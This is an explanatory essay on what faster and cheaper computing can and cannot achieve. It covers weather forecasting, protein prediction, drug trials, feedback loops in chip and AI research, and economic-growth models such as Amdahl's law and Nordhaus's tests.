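Extra speed can also make a better method affordable. In the late 1970s, oil companies couldn't afford the calculations needed to map underground rock in three dimensions from reflected sound waves, so they pieced together flat slices. By 1982 computers were fast enough. According to figures that Thompson and colleagues cite, about 70% of wells succeed with three-dimensional surveys and 30–35% without them. Such gains are hard to predict from a fitted line. Weather forecasting may be next. Many researchers want global models with a grid spacing of one kilometre, which is fine enough to represent mountain ranges properly. These models would need about 2,000 times as much computing. In the middle case, a weather service could reach that by 2050 if it also spent two or three times as much money.

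### What speed cannot supply

The atmosphere is chaotic, meaning small differences in its present state grow into large ones later. If small errors in the starting measurements doubled every two days, forecasting ten days further ahead with the same accuracy would require measurements 32 times as accurate. A faster computer can combine the available measurements better and follow the weather on a finer grid, but it can't measure the air between the instruments. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that even much better measurements would bring limited gains, because errors at the smallest scales grow fastest. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks.

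Weather forecasters can put extra computing to good use by running a model 50 or 100 times from slightly different starting points. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the forecast is. This gives users better probabilities, but it hardly extends how far ahead anyone can predict whether it will rain on a given day. *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), still describes the third and fourth weeks as a very challenging range, even for predicting average conditions.

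Missing data limits other programs more simply. An oil company that has not surveyed a stretch of seabed can't calculate what lies beneath it.

Some problems are undecidable, which means that no program can solve every case, however long it runs. The classic example is deciding whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program *H* could always answer this correctly. A programmer could then write a second program that uses *H* to predict whether it will stop itself, and then does the opposite of what *H* predicts. *H* would be wrong about this program, so *H* cannot exist. This proof does not depend on speed, so it applies equally to a computer a million times faster. The limit has modest practical importance, because software engineers can still check many particular programs.

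Faster computers don't speed up the physical processes that experiments measure. To learn whether patients are still healthy two years after a treatment, doctors must run a trial for at least two years.

### Weather forecasts that learn from data

Everything so far concerns reading A, in which familiar programs run on faster machines. Under reading B, developers can also use computing to train narrow systems. Weather forecasting is a good place to compare the two readings because the same centres run both kinds of program.

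A conventional forecast repeatedly solves physical equations for each cell of the atmosphere. NOAA's global model takes about two and a half hours to do this on tens of thousands of processors, an official told WVTF in *NOAA and the AI frontier* (2026). A learned model learns from past weather records how the atmosphere tends to change over the next few hours, then applies that step repeatedly to forecast days ahead.

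The European weather centre ECMWF began building a prototype of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) in early 2023, according to Chantry (2026), and put the system into regular use in February 2025. The learned model is more accurate than the centre's physics-based one for most forecasts, with errors 5–15% lower up to 15 days ahead. The relation between computing and error in NOAA's three-day forecasts implies that a 10% reduction in error would have taken roughly 20 times the computing. The comparison is rough because the two organisations measure different things.

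The learned model also uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast, according to ECMWF (2025). NOAA introduced its own learned models in December 2025, and one of them makes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes with 0.3% of the computing that the conventional model needs, as Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*. Within about three years, a change of method reduced the energy and computing needed for a weather forecast by a factor similar to the total improvement expected by 2050 in the middle hardware forecast.

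These savings don't account for training. Part of ECMWF's saving comes from using a coarser grid, with a spacing of 31 kilometres instead of 9. Doubling the spacing in all three dimensions cuts the work of a physics-based model about eightfold, so such a model would itself need only about one-fortieth of the computing at 31 kilometres. The coarser learned model tends to underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones, although it predicts their paths better. ECMWF still regards its physics-based system as indispensable for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere with the oceans and land.

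Conventional computing also produced much of the data the new models learned from. ECMWF builds its main historical record, which covers more than 50 years, by using a physics-based model to combine scattered observations into a complete picture of the atmosphere (Pinnington, 2026). A NOAA official quoted by Jacobs attributes much of the learned models' skill to training on records of this kind. The learned models in regular use also depend on conventional methods to estimate the present state of the atmosphere from the latest observations, according to ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction*.

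Decades of physics-based calculation helped create the training data, and machine-learning chips made the training practical. The new method then found patterns that the equations had missed or represented poorly, without needing a faster computer for the daily forecast.

Machine learning has extended the range of useful weather forecasts by about a day. NOAA's set of learned forecasts stays useful 18 to 24 hours longer than its conventional set, and in early tests a combination of the two beat either one alone, according to MeriTalk's *NOAA Launches First-Ever AI-Powered ‘Ensemble’ Forecast System*. Hurricane forecasters gained about the same from a Google DeepMind model, whose three-day forecasts are as good as two-day forecasts used to be, as The Straits Times reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). An extra day to evacuate a coast may save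 many lives, but forecasts still fall well short of the limit that chaos sets on how far ahead weather can be predicted.

### Protein structures and new drugs

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. By one early estimate, a medium-sized protein has about 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes. Using a computer 780 times faster would be equivalent to removing about three of those 300 zeros, so checking every shape was never realistic.

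DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict a protein's shape from its amino-acid sequence by training on structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment over several decades. In the 2020 round of the protein-structure prediction contest, it scored about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of experiments. DeepMind has since published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its researchers shared half of the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry.

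The computing used for the leading predictions grew about 29,000-fold in six years, by Thompson and colleagues' count. On the fitted line, that increase corresponds to a gain of 30 points. At the rate in the Rosetta@home table for the hardest proteins, however, it would have added little more than one point. Most of the progress therefore seems to have come from the new method and the data it learned from. Computing was still necessary, since nobody could have trained AlphaFold 2 on 1990s computers, but the amount was not enormous. By 2021 the leading system used about 1.2 × 10²² operations, which a single H100 could perform in five months at its theoretical peak.

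A protein's structure is only a starting point for making a medicine. Chemists also need a molecule that attaches firmly to the protein, reaches the right part of the body and does little harm elsewhere. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins combine with other molecules. In February 2026, DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs announced a system that also estimates how tightly a drug will attach. The company says the system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult set of test cases. No independent group has replicated this result, according to The Pharma Letter's profile *Isomorphic Labs*.

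Results in patients have come more slowly. In July 2025 the president of Isomorphic Labs told Fortune that the company was preparing for human trials (Nolan 2025). When it raised another $5 billion on 17 November 2026, it was still describing results from before human testing and "setting the stage for clinical entry" (Isomorphic Labs 2026).

As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In a late-stage trial, it cleared the skin completely in 35% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14% for a rival pill. The FDA is due to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

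The company that discovered zasocitinib used both physics-based simulation and machine learning, so BioSpace's description of the drug as AI-designed, in *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*, is open to dispute. Physics-based simulation falls under reading A, so if the drug succeeds, its success will be partly due to conventional programs on fast computers.

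Clinical trials are the bottleneck in drug development because faster computers do not shorten them. The first phase takes several months, the second up to two years and the third between one and four years. Bilodeau (2026) notes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion. Suppose a drug takes 15 years, six of them in trials. If computers did all the other work instantly, the drug would still take six years, so development would be only 2.5 times as fast.

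Narrow systems could help more by choosing drug candidates that are less likely to fail. About 70% of drugs pass the first phase of trials, 33% the second and 25–30% the third, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Only six or seven in every hundred that enter trials get through all three, so doubling that share would yield twice as many medicines from the same number of candidates. There is still little evidence that narrow systems can achieve this. Bilodeau reports that the few AI-discovered drugs tested so far have done better than usual in the first phase, which mainly checks safety, but that the advantage may not last into later trials. One of them, a candidate for the nerve disease ALS, did not get past an early trial.

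Better data may matter as much as better programs. Isomorphic Labs says in written evidence to the UK Parliament that drugs supported by human genetic evidence are more than 2.5 times as likely to succeed in trials. Researchers have to collect the genetic evidence from people, and a faster computer can only help them analyse it.

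## Whether faster computers speed up the making of faster computers

Engineers use computers to design new ones, so a faster computer might reduce the time it takes to develop the next one. If it does, the forecasts for 2050 are too low, because they are all based on a fixed doubling time.

### The speed explosion

The best-known version of the argument comes from an essay that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, whose key lines Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, reproduces. Suppose that two years of research are enough to double computing speed. Suppose also that the researchers are programs of human ability running on the newest computers. They need two years for the first doubling. After that they think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of research in one calendar year, and the doubling after that takes six months. The total time is

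2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and speed would become infinite at the end of the fourth year. Chalmers adds that if each generation of machines were also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would pass every finite level within the same four years.

This series assumes that the researchers move to new hardware only when a full doubling is ready. If they upgrade continuously, the runaway comes sooner. Let *s* be computing speed relative to the start and *T* the doubling time at the start. With human researchers, speed grows in the ordinary exponential way, d*s*/d*t* = (ln 2/*T*) × *s*. Researchers who think *s* times as fast do *s* years of work in each calendar year, which adds a second factor of *s*:

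d*s*/d*t* = (ln 2/*T*) × *s*²

The solution is *s* = 1/(1 − *t* ln 2/*T*), which becomes infinite when *t* reaches *T*/ln 2. With a doubling time of two years, this happens after about 2.9 years.

The AI pioneer Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already published a version in which the artificial scientists become more numerous instead of faster. He wrote *c* for the size of the computer-science community, human and artificial together, with the human community counting as 1. He wrote *x* for the computing power that a dollar buys and *R* for the rate of spending on artificial scientists:

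d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* × *c*

In the first equation, the same budget adds more scientists as computing gets cheaper, and in the second, computing gets cheaper faster when there are more scientists. Solomonoff chose *A* so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. He then supposed that 10,000 machines of human ability would cost $100 million, a price he expected around 2025, and that somebody would spend $10 million a year on them. Under these assumptions, the community would become infinitely large after about 11 years, or about 21 years with a tenth of that budget.

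None of these infinities can happen. Chalmers points out that a finite supply of energy rules them out, and Solomonoff took the infinity in his own equations as a sign that the equations stop being valid as it approaches. He expected the research community to become perhaps 100 times larger. Even a speed explosion that soon ran into physical limits would still be dramatic. The central estimate is that ordinary chips could become about 75 times more efficient, which is roughly six doublings. The series would use these up in just under four years, compared with 15 years in the middle forecast.

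### Using computers and running on them

When Yudkowsky first posted the argument to a mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. A reply later that day conceded that computers would first need roughly human intelligence, but argued that speed alone would be enough from then on.

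The whole argument depends on that starting condition. The doublings come faster only because the researchers are programs, which run faster on faster computers. A human engineer with a computer twice as fast still thinks at the same rate. The speed explosion therefore falls under reading C, in which a mind of human ability runs at high speed.

A weaker loop exists without strong AI. Sullivan (1998), writing to the same list, noted that programs already helped engineers lay out new chips and simulate them before building them. He doubted that people could have designed the processors of the day without using the previous generation. But progress had so far been exponential, and he saw no reason why this loop should make it explosive.

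Yudkowsky later proposed a thought experiment to test the strength of this loop in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). He imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that they could learn nothing from the hardware. Yudkowsky, who did not work at Intel, guessed that the next doubling would then take 17 months instead of 18. With computers ten years out of date, he thought it might take 19. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together and pay for more of them, although he allowed that simulating the physics of a new chip technology might be harder.

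If the engineers themselves ran on the chips, however, hardware six doublings ahead would make research 64 times as fast. To get this result, Yudkowsky had to assume that robots and sensors improved at the same rate as the chips, and that the customers and investors ran on the chips too. Hutter also notes that factory machines would still have to make the hardware. So the speed explosion requires strong AI, but a human-level mind that could design a chip in an afternoon would still have to wait for a factory to make it. Yudkowsky (1998) described the series as an illustration of positive feedback and said that it "does not describe a plausible situation".

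### How much of the work is computation

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit on a process when only part of it speeds up. It is the reason why a program with a small sequential part gains so little from extra processors. The same calculation works for the cycle of designing and building a new generation of computers. If a share *p* of the cycle is computation and computers become *s* times faster, the new cycle takes

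*T* × ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

However large *s* becomes, this can't fall below *T*(1 − *p*). The figures below start from a 24-month cycle and assume that each cycle doubles computing speed.

| Length of cycle, in months | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Second | 20.4 | 13.2 | 12 |
| Third | 18.6 | 7.8 | 6 |
| Fourth | 17.7 | 5.1 | 3 |
| Fifth | 17.3 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
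| Shortest possible | 16.8 | 2.4 | 0 |

Speed becomes infinite in a finite time only if *p* is exactly 1. For any smaller share, growth settles into an ordinary exponential with a shorter doubling time. When *p* is 0.3, speed doubles 16 times in the 24 years to 2050 instead of 12, so computers end up 16 times faster than they would without the feedback. This gain is large, but smaller than the gap between the middle and high forecasts.

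With a share of 0.9, the six doublings that remain in ordinary chips would take less than five years, compared with just under four for a complete loop, where *p* is 1. In practice, then, it matters much more whether *p* is closer to 0.3 or to 0.9 than whether it reaches 1.

There seems to be no published measurement of *p*, and the evidence about it is rough. Yudkowsky guessed that computers from ten years ahead would shorten the 18-month cycle to 17 months. At one doubling every 18 months, those computers would be about 100 times faster and would remove nearly all the time spent on computation, so his guess implies that *p* is about 0.06. His guess of 19 months with old computers doesn't fit that value. With machines 100 times slower and the same amount of computing to do, a share of 0.06 would stretch the cycle to about ten years. The 19-month figure makes sense only if Intel could make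 up for the slower machines by buying many more of them, as he assumed.

The physical steps limit how high *p* can be. A silicon wafer takes about three months to pass through an advanced factory, where machines deposit, pattern and etch layers of material in hundreds of stages. If engineers need one batch of trial chips and one corrected batch, production takes six months of a 24-month cycle, so *p* can't be higher than 0.75 even if all the remaining work is computation. The real value must be a good deal lower, since developing a new generation of transistors takes many rounds of experiments. Building the factory takes longer still. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC started work on its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Companies can build a factory while they design the chips for it, so not all of the construction time adds to the cycle,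 but the construction itself takes just as long.

Narrow machine-learning systems have begun to take over parts of chip design. In 2021, researchers at Google reported that such a system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a task that took engineers months. Other specialists have disputed how much better it was than existing software. Even if Google's claim is right, layout is only one of many design steps, and speeding it up does not make manufacturing faster.

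Simulation could also replace some physical tests. If engineers trusted a simulation enough to skip a batch of trial chips, computing time would replace three months of factory time, and *p* would rise. The Amdahl calculation treats *p* as fixed, so it could understate the feedback if faster computers made many such replacements possible.

Faster computers make bigger chips possible, but bigger chips also take more work to simulate. A chip with twice as many transistors takes at least twice as much work, so engineers whose computers are twice as fast finish the simulation no sooner than they finished the last one. This may be why the loop Sullivan described has produced steady growth rather than runaway growth.

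The historical record fits this explanation. The computers on which engineers design chips have become many thousands of times faster since the 1970s, yet the doubling time for energy efficiency lengthened from 1.5 years before 2000 to 2.7 years afterwards. Progress should have accelerated if computation had been holding up the work. Other things changed as well, above all the loss of the easy gains from shrinking transistors, so faster computers may have helped, but too little to make up for those losses.

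### More researchers for the same progress

Solomonoff assumed that twice as many researchers would improve computers twice as fast. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, doubted that the history of computing supported this kind of assumption. He wrote that far more people worked on hardware than before but progress had not sped up in proportion, and he asked whether anyone had figures.

The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues later estimated, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), that doubling the density of components on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, as in Solomonoff's second equation, an 18-fold increase would have cut a two-year doubling time to about six weeks. Instead, the extra researchers only maintained the old pace. Bloom and colleagues also found rising research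 effort and falling research productivity in other industries.

In semiconductors, progress per unit of research effort has fallen by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which reported on an earlier draft of the study. Doubling every two years means growing by about 41% a year, so each 1% improvement in chips made further research about 0.2% less productive.

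This would hardly delay a true speed explosion, because researchers who run on the chips speed up much faster than the problems get harder. If density is a fair stand-in for speed, the *s*² in the continuous equation becomes *s* to the power of about 1.8, and speed becomes infinite after 3.6 years instead of 2.9.

Falling research productivity is a much bigger problem for human engineers with better tools. When *p* is 0.3, even infinitely fast computers would make their work only 1.4 times as fast. At the historical rate, the decline in productivity would cancel that gain in about five years. The Amdahl calculation is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that each doubling takes no more work than the one before.

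Chipmakers have had to keep adding researchers to sustain exponential progress. If they stopped and nothing else changed, chips would improve about 140-fold in 24 years, compared with about 4,000-fold with a doubling every two years. By the end of that period, a doubling would take more than five years.

That outcome would be a mild form of the levelling-off that Vinge expected for the early 2000s if people could not automate design work. He wrote that computer tools had already freed engineers from "most low-level drudgery", but he doubted that anything short of a machine mind could take over the rest. He compared the result to the end of progress that the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted. By 1998 he saw software, rather than hardware, as the bottleneck. In an exchange among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he ranked a future with no singularity, because people never learned to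 manage complex software, as the second most likely outcome.

Clock speeds did stall close to Vinge's date, but because of heat, and chips kept gaining components for many years afterwards. Chipmakers hired more engineers, and design software took over more of the routine work. Vinge underestimated how far people could get with narrow tools. But he was probably right that the need for human design work would hold progress back, and overcoming this has taken a growing number of researchers.

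### AI systems that do the research

Since 2025, most new work on this kind of feedback has been about AI systems that help improve AI. The main question is whether they could cause an intelligence explosion through better algorithms, without new hardware. The clearest examples so far are modest. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on language models, found improvements that cut the time needed to train such models by 1%.

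A version of Amdahl's problem also applies to AI research. Researchers test their ideas by running experiments, and large experiments take a lot of computing. If thousands of artificial researchers produced ideas faster than the computers could test them, the speed of the tests would limit progress. How severe that limit would be depends largely on whether more thought can replace experiments, for example by finding better ideas or by getting the same information from smaller tests.

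Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. From how the ratio of computing to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages, they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above 1, more thinking can largely make up for a shortage of computing, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops progress, however much thinking is available.

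When they counted raw computing, the elasticity was 2.58, easily high enough for an explosion to be possible. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the size of its latest models, the elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all. The results differ because computing became much cheaper, while a full-sized experiment became more expensive as models grew.

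The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used one-third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. With that ratio fixed, the number of full-sized experiments never changes in their data, so they warn that the −0.10 estimate could be badly wrong.

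Diminishing returns look like a smaller obstacle to AI research than the need for computing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates of whether a growing number of AI researchers would outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates if the ratio is above 1, and the central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. These estimates assume that AI already does all the research, and they rest on limited data. A similar calculation from the semiconductor figures gives about 5, so chip research would probably accelerate even more strongly if machines could do all of it, but the obstacle is again the work they can't do.

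That part may shrink as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that all have to be done, some of which only people can do. In the model, better technology makes the AI cheaper to run. It also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do, which raises *p* in Amdahl's law. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, so it can't show whether that would become the next bottleneck.

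The debate about AI research also involves more than speed. A chip-layout program that runs a thousand times faster still only lays out chips; it doesn't start choosing which experiments to run or working out why a batch failed. The systems that now help with AI research can take on new kinds of task because they are becoming more general, and by the end of the process the model describes, they would have much of the ability that defines strong AI.

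Even with these systems, the loop doesn't yet seem to sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more human researchers or training computing only if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9% a point since the first coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI has sped up engineers' work. The figure is rough, and they think it has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

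Cunningham and colleagues review survey and benchmark results suggesting that AI systems are becoming more useful for finding better algorithms. But Amdahl's law limits how much this can speed up research as a whole. If AI did half of the work instantly, research would go only twice as fast, assuming the other half didn't get slower.

Faster hardware still matters in this loop. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms have depended on growing amounts of computing, and that shortages of power or capital could slow this growth. If experiments are the main bottleneck, cheaper computing would speed up AI research directly, though it can't supply researchers.

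## What cheaper computing does to economic growth

Computers could transform the economy without improving any faster than they do now, if output responds strongly enough to cheaper computing. The past is a good test of this, because the price of computing has already fallen by far more than anyone expects it to fall by 2050.

### The record so far

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 devices, from early mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006, with a clerk working by hand. After inflation, the price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Nearly all of the fall came after 1945, since the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were only about ten times as fast as a skilled clerk. In the six decades after the Second World War, the price of computing relative to wages fell almost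 eight times as fast as the price of electricity did in its first half-century.

Growth in the rich countries did not explode as computing became cheaper. The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that US growth stayed at its usual rate of about 2% a year, although a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s. In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Timothy Taylor wonders whether anyone who knew in 1970 how cheap computing would become would have predicted another half-century of 2% growth.

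Kurzweil's reasoning implied that US output should grow by at least 3.5% a year from about 2002, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited*. By 2024, growth had exceeded that rate only in 2004 and in 2021, when the economy was rebounding from the pandemic.

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. This puzzle, known as the Solow paradox, seemed for a while to be resolved. Output per hour of work in the United States had grown by about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s, but from 1995 to 2004 it grew by about 3% a year. Growth then fell back to about 1.5%. The surge left output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been, which is a substantial gain but far smaller than that of an industrial revolution.

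Computing seems to have caused much of the surge. Thompson and colleagues cite studies in which information technology accounts for nearly all the late-1990s improvement in total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital can't explain. They also cite an estimate that information technology has supplied more than a third of all productivity growth since 1974. As productivity grew by a little under 2% a year on average, computing must have contributed at least 0.6 percentage points a year. That contribution is already included in the 2%, so if computing keeps contributing at the same rate, it will help to keep growth where it is.

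Nordhaus explains why such a steep fall in price had such a modest effect. As a first approximation, the benefit from improving one kind of capital is proportional to its share of the total capital stock. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of US capital in 1945 and only 2.3% in 2000. Much of a computer's price is also for parts that don't do the computing. In late 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809 and the processor inside it $218, so a free processor would have made the machine only 27% cheaper.

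Falling prices also led people to use computers for less valuable work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth*. A firm that could afford only one computer would have used it for payroll or accounts, but a firm that could afford a thousand might use the last one to display the lunch menu.

### Why the size of the gain depends on substitution

Two numbers largely determine how much an economy gains from cheaper computing. The first is the cost share, *s*, the fraction of all production costs that firms spend on computing. The second is the elasticity of substitution, σ, between computing and inputs such as labour, buildings and fuel. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to those inputs, firms use about σ% more of it relative to them. As the price of computing falls, its share of costs therefore stays the same if σ is exactly 1, shrinks if σ is below 1, and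 grows if σ is above 1.

Suppose computing becomes *A* times as productive and the amounts of all other inputs stay fixed. In the standard model, output is then multiplied by

*Y* = [(1 − *s*) + *s* × *A*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

or, when σ is 1, by *A*^*s*.

With an elasticity of 0.5, the first formula simplifies to 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*A*), which has the same form as Amdahl's law. Even if computing became infinitely productive, output would rise by a factor of only 1/(1 − *s*), or 5.3% for a cost share of 5%. That share is a reasonable round figure, since the information-technology industry has produced roughly 3–4.5% of US output since the mid-1980s. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015) uses a much broader measure that includes telecommunications and comes to about 11% of US output in 2002. With that share, the maximum gain would be 12%.

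The table below applies the formula to the 24 years from 2026 to 2050, with a starting share of 5%. The figures in brackets are computing's average contribution to annual growth.

| Elasticity | Computing 780 times as productive (middle forecast) | 65,000 times (high forecast) | A million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Output × 1.05 (0.2%) | × 1.05 (0.2%) | × 1.05 (0.2%) |
| 1 | × 1.4 (1.4%) | × 1.7 (2.3%) | × 2.0 (2.9%) |
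| 1.25 | × 1.9 (2.8%) | × 5.6 (7.4%) | × 16 (12%) |

If output grew by 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, it would increase about 540-fold over the same period. Every figure in the table is far lower. In the middle forecast, output would increase only 40-fold, or by about 17% a year, even with perfect substitution, where computing can replace any amount of labour, land or fuel.

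The calculation leaves out reinvestment. If the elasticity is above 1, computing takes a growing share of costs as it gets cheaper, so firms would use some of the extra output to buy more computers, which would raise output again. Growth could then accelerate without limit. An elasticity below 1 rules this out, but the ceiling on output rises as the elasticity approaches 1. With a cost share of 5%, infinitely productive computing would raise output by 23% if the elasticity were 0.8 and by 59% if it were 0.9.

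### Nordhaus's tests

In his 2015 paper, Nordhaus turned this reasoning into a set of tests. He built a growth model in which the amount of labour is constant, information capital (roughly, computers and software) becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1.25. Output growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, points out that, oddly, growth in the model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. It accelerates because information capital, the fast-improving input, gains weight over time.

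Even with an elasticity that favours an explosion, the model takes far longer than the 24 years to 2050 to produce one. But computing improves by about 32% a year in the middle forecast, and a faster rate would make the explosion come sooner.

Nordhaus first tested whether consumers are shifting their spending towards goods that technology makes cheaper. If they are not, the economy may suffer from the economist William Baumol's "cost disease". It takes as many musicians and as much time to perform a string quartet as it did two centuries ago. But the musicians' pay has to keep up with wages elsewhere, or they would find other work, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people still want concerts, a growing share of their spending goes to the part of the economy where productivity hardly improves, which slows overall growth.

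He used US data on up to 90 categories of consumer spending since 1929 and compared changes in price with changes in spending. Over the whole period, goods that became relatively more expensive took a larger share of spending, as Baumol would have predicted. The relationship was weak and may have reversed after 1990, though that result was not statistically significant. For a selection of well-measured industries, he calculated that the shift slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, mostly because of petrol.

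The other six tests concern production. If information capital were taking over the economy, each of the trends in the first column should appear.

| Predicted trend | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | Averaged 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, drifting slightly downwards | Fail |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Pass |
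| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster relative to wages | Prices fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s, 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Fail |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Ratio of capital to output fell 1.2% a year in the 1990s, 0.2% in 2000–2012 | Fail |
| Information capital makes up a rising share of all capital | Software rose from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012, but computers fell from 0.7% to 0.5% | Pass |
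| Wages grow faster | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Fail |

Five of the seven tests fail, including the one on consumers. Nordhaus used the two that pass to estimate a date for the singularity, which he defined as the year in which growth exceeds 20%. In his model, this happens once capital receives about 80% of all income. Extending the trend in capital's share since 2000 puts the singularity at about 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital puts it more than a century away.

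Both dates are uncertain and may well be too early. Capital's share has risen by only about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990, and at that rate it would take roughly two centuries to reach 80%. Nordhaus also reports suspicions that much of the rise comes from housing or measurement errors. The share of information capital, including research and development, rose from 4.6% in 1960 to 9.1% in 1990 but had reached only 10.1% by 2012.

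In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and on a model with strong assumptions about technology. Roodman's curve, which gives a date of 2047, uses a far longer record. But the same commenter thought that periods of slow growth tend to persist, and that accounting for this would delay Roodman's date by at least 20 to 40 years.

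The data are also old, ending before the boom in AI data centres, which has probably raised computing's share of investment. This is a serious weakness for predicting what AI will do. It matters less for estimating the effect of speed alone, because computers in the decades covered mostly ran conventional programs on ever faster hardware, as in reading A.

### Weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones applied Baumol's argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They divided production into tasks and assumed that machines gradually take over more of them. As automated output becomes plentiful, its price falls, and people spend a growing share of their money on whatever remains hard to automate. For example, machines do most of the work that farmhands once did, but agriculture now makes up only about 1% of the US economy. The economists found that growth could explode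 if machines did every task, including research, but that bottlenecks might prevent this if some tasks were left to people.

Jones calls these bottlenecks weak links. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, however well the other parts worked. Jones notes that computers can invert a matrix (a standard operation on a table of numbers) very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

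*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) tried to measure how much this matters. In its model, every task is essential and the elasticity between tasks is below 1. The paper cites Alwyn Young's estimate of 0.4–0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour. This gives some support for using 0.5 in the formula, although the estimate covers capital in general, and computers may replace labour more easily than lorries or warehouses do.

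In the model, a firm automates a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. Because the two cost the same at the moment of the switch, the gain comes only afterwards, as machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the productivity of capital has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labour.

They then calculated what would have happened if machines had improved at their historical rates but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Total factor productivity in the US private business sector would have grown 87% less between 1950 and 2023. Making machines better at the tasks they already did therefore accounted for very little of the growth.

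Faster computers contributed more to growth than the 87% figure suggests, because they are one reason firms automated new tasks. Cheaper computing will eventually lead a firm to switch to a program when the program can already do a job but costs more than a clerk, though it makes no difference if no program can do the job.

The estimates are also rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a method they call "heroic". Their February draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put the gap between capital and labour at five points or more, but they had lowered the estimate to three by the end of March.

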